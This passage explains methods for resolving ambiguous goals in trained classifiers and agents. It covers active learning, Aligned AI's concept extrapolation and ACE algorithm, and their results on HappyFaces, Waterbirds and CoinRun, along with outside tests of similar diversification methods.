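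One approach, called active learning, keeps every rule that fits the examples and looks for an image on which those rules disagree. In the two-cue example, two questions are enough to choose among the four rules that fit.

| Rule | Is a dark tank a target? | Is bright, empty ground a target? |
|---|---|---|
| "Shape" | yes | no |
| "Brightness" | no | yes |
| "Shape and brightness" | no | no |
| "Shape or brightness" | yes | yes |

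More cues require more questions. If five binary cues always agree in the example images, $2^{30}$ rules fit those images. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number, so the system needs at least 30 answers to find the right rule unless it can rule some out beforehand.

The system must also be able to represent the right distinctions. Taylor and colleagues point out that a classifier can be unsure about the effect of light only if it has some variable for light, and that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident instead. They also object that the usual guarantees no longer hold if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks, because the new images then depend on the classifier's own behaviour.

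### Smiling faces labelled "SAD"

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI call their version of the idea concept extrapolation. A system works out the different ways its goal could extend to new situations, then asks a person to choose. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents the company's test, HappyFaces. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". A second, unlabelled set also includes smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY".

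A program has to produce two classifiers from these images, one for the expression and one for the word, because the designers might have wanted either. A program that learned only the word and used it for both classifiers would average 75% on a balanced test, so only scores above that count as progress.

The task gets harder as images with conflicting cues become rarer. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled images had conflicting cues, and averaged 90.3% over shares from 0 to 30%. One reader objected that the task is more like sorting images into four clusters than coping with a new situation. Another asked what would stop people from cropping out the word. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the two cues are. Engineers building a real recogniser, however, should use any such knowledge they have.

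### How the method finds a second rule

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe the company's algorithm in detail. It trains two classifiers together:

1. Both must give the right answers on the labelled images.
2. On the unlabelled images, the program finds those on which the two are most likely to disagree.
3. It trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those images, and leaves the rest alone.
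4. It repeats this as the classifiers change, until each settles on its own rule.

For two classifiers with settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the part of the penalty that encourages disagreement is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x_j,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_j,\theta_2)\big]$$

Here $T_{01}$ holds the $k$ images most likely to get a "no" from the first classifier and a "yes" from the second, and $T_{10}$ holds the $k$ images most likely to get the reverse. The penalty $\ell$ is small when a classifier confidently gives the listed answer. The user sets $k$ by assuming a minimum share of conflicting images. If that share is too high, the program forces the classifiers to disagree about images on which the real cues agree.

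Daniels and colleagues tested the algorithm on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, though a few labelled images break the pattern. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
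| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% in conflict | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% in conflict | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis, the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, encourages two classifiers to be statistically independent. ACE was clearly better at recovering the background as a separate rule, but its lead over DivDis on birds was within the variation between runs. A poor choice of the assumed share lowered its score in the worst group by 17 points. Daniels and colleagues add that the two classifiers can learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature, in which case neither may be the rule the designers meant.

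### Back to the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game itself. They first trained their agent with the coin at the end of each level. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and ACE produced two candidate rewards: one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. The agent then practised with that reward.

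| Agent | Coin reached, in 50,000 new levels |
|---|---|
| Simple routine of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.7% |

A single answer from a person thus added about six points. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, so it had learned at least partly to seek the coin. It still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures were avoidable. The ACE agent had also practised on the new levels, while the standard agent had not.

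### Tests by other researchers

The published results for ACE come from people connected with Aligned AI, which is seeking a patent on it, and there seems to be no outside test on HappyFaces. Researchers in Switzerland tested two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). DivDis worked best when half of the unlabelled images were conflicting, and D-BAT when all of them were. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other proportions.

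The second-best combination of network design and pretraining also scored up to 20 points lower than the best. Without changing the labelled images, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled images that made one network succeed and another do no better than guessing, then reverse the result with a different choice. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results. These figures depend on someone always picking the best classifier, so real users could do worse. ACE was designed to depend less on the share of conflicting images, but its results on Waterbirds still depended on the share its user assumed.

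All these methods need unlabelled images in which one cue appears without the other. MSTAR would be of little use, because vehicle type and ground are correlated throughout the dataset. Drones record far more video than anyone can label, so an army may already have pictures of tanks in snow that could reveal an ambiguity. But it will have no pictures of a new camouflage pattern until the enemy starts using it.
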